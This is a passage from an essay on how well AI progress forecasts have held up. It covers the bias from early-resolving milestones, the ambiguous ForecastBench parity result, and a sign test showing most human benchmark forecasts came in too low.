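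Forecasts of dates have a further problem, because events that happen early are the first to resolve. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast. Todd's own forecast had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

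It is still a single miss from a long list of milestones. Suppose researchers correctly give 50 milestones a 10% chance each of arriving by the end of 2026. About five will arrive by then, all long before their median dates, and the other 45 will be unresolved. Scoring only the resolved milestones would make the forecasts look consistently too slow. A fair score compares the number of milestones reached with the sum of the probabilities for all 50, which is five. Todd's October scorecard has a mild form of this problem, because a forecast for December can already be too low in October but not yet too high.

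Sometimes it isn't clear whether a milestone has arrived. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting skill. Later, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tested the null hypothesis that AI and superforecasters were equally accurate, and reported p-values of 0.41, 0.16 and 0.15 for three of the leading AI submissions. Those results are compatible with parity, a small AI lead, or AI still being slightly behind.

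Others argue that forecasts overestimated AI's progress on practical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to Naam, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. This is evidence against using METR's measure, which covers tasks that a program can score, to forecast AI's performance at messier work, but it doesn't show that forecasts of the measure itself were wrong.

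The remaining question is how many independent occasions there have been. These are the main sets of human benchmark forecasts:

| Forecast date | Outcomes due | Forecasters | Outcomes above the median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | June 2022 | Hypermind | 3 of 4 |
| Mid-2022 | By mid-2025 | Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | 4 of 4 |
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2025 | AI Digest survey | 4 of 5 |
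| August 2025 | December 2026 | Todd, as a member of the expert panel | 2 of 2, both reached early |

Thirteen of the 15 outcomes are above the forecast. A sign test that treats them as independent gives a p-value of 0.007. But the forecasts were made on only four dates, and some of the periods they cover overlap. Counting each date once gives four out of four and a p-value of 0.125. The table leaves out AI 2027's SWE-bench forecast, which was too high, and the Metaculus questions, which had no single forecast date. Adding AI 2027 as a fifth date gives four out of five and a p-value of 0.375, the same as for the survey alone.

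The time-horizon forecasts add little to this count because they mostly share one error. The superforecasters' 3.5 hours, the Manifold median and Cotra's 24 hours all lie on or near METR's published trends, so they missed mostly because growth did not stay near its long-run average. On MATH in 2021 there was hardly any trend to extend, and the miss came from the forecasters' own judgement.

Mechanical trend extrapolations have missed in both directions. The one for training compute was too high by 12 doublings between 2017 and 2023, while the one for time horizons was too low by two doublings in a year. Human forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, although errors were close to zero in the one large survey whose respondents already expected rapid progress. Adding a fixed correction for this underestimation would have improved the 2021 and 2022 forecasts of MATH but worsened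 the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified.
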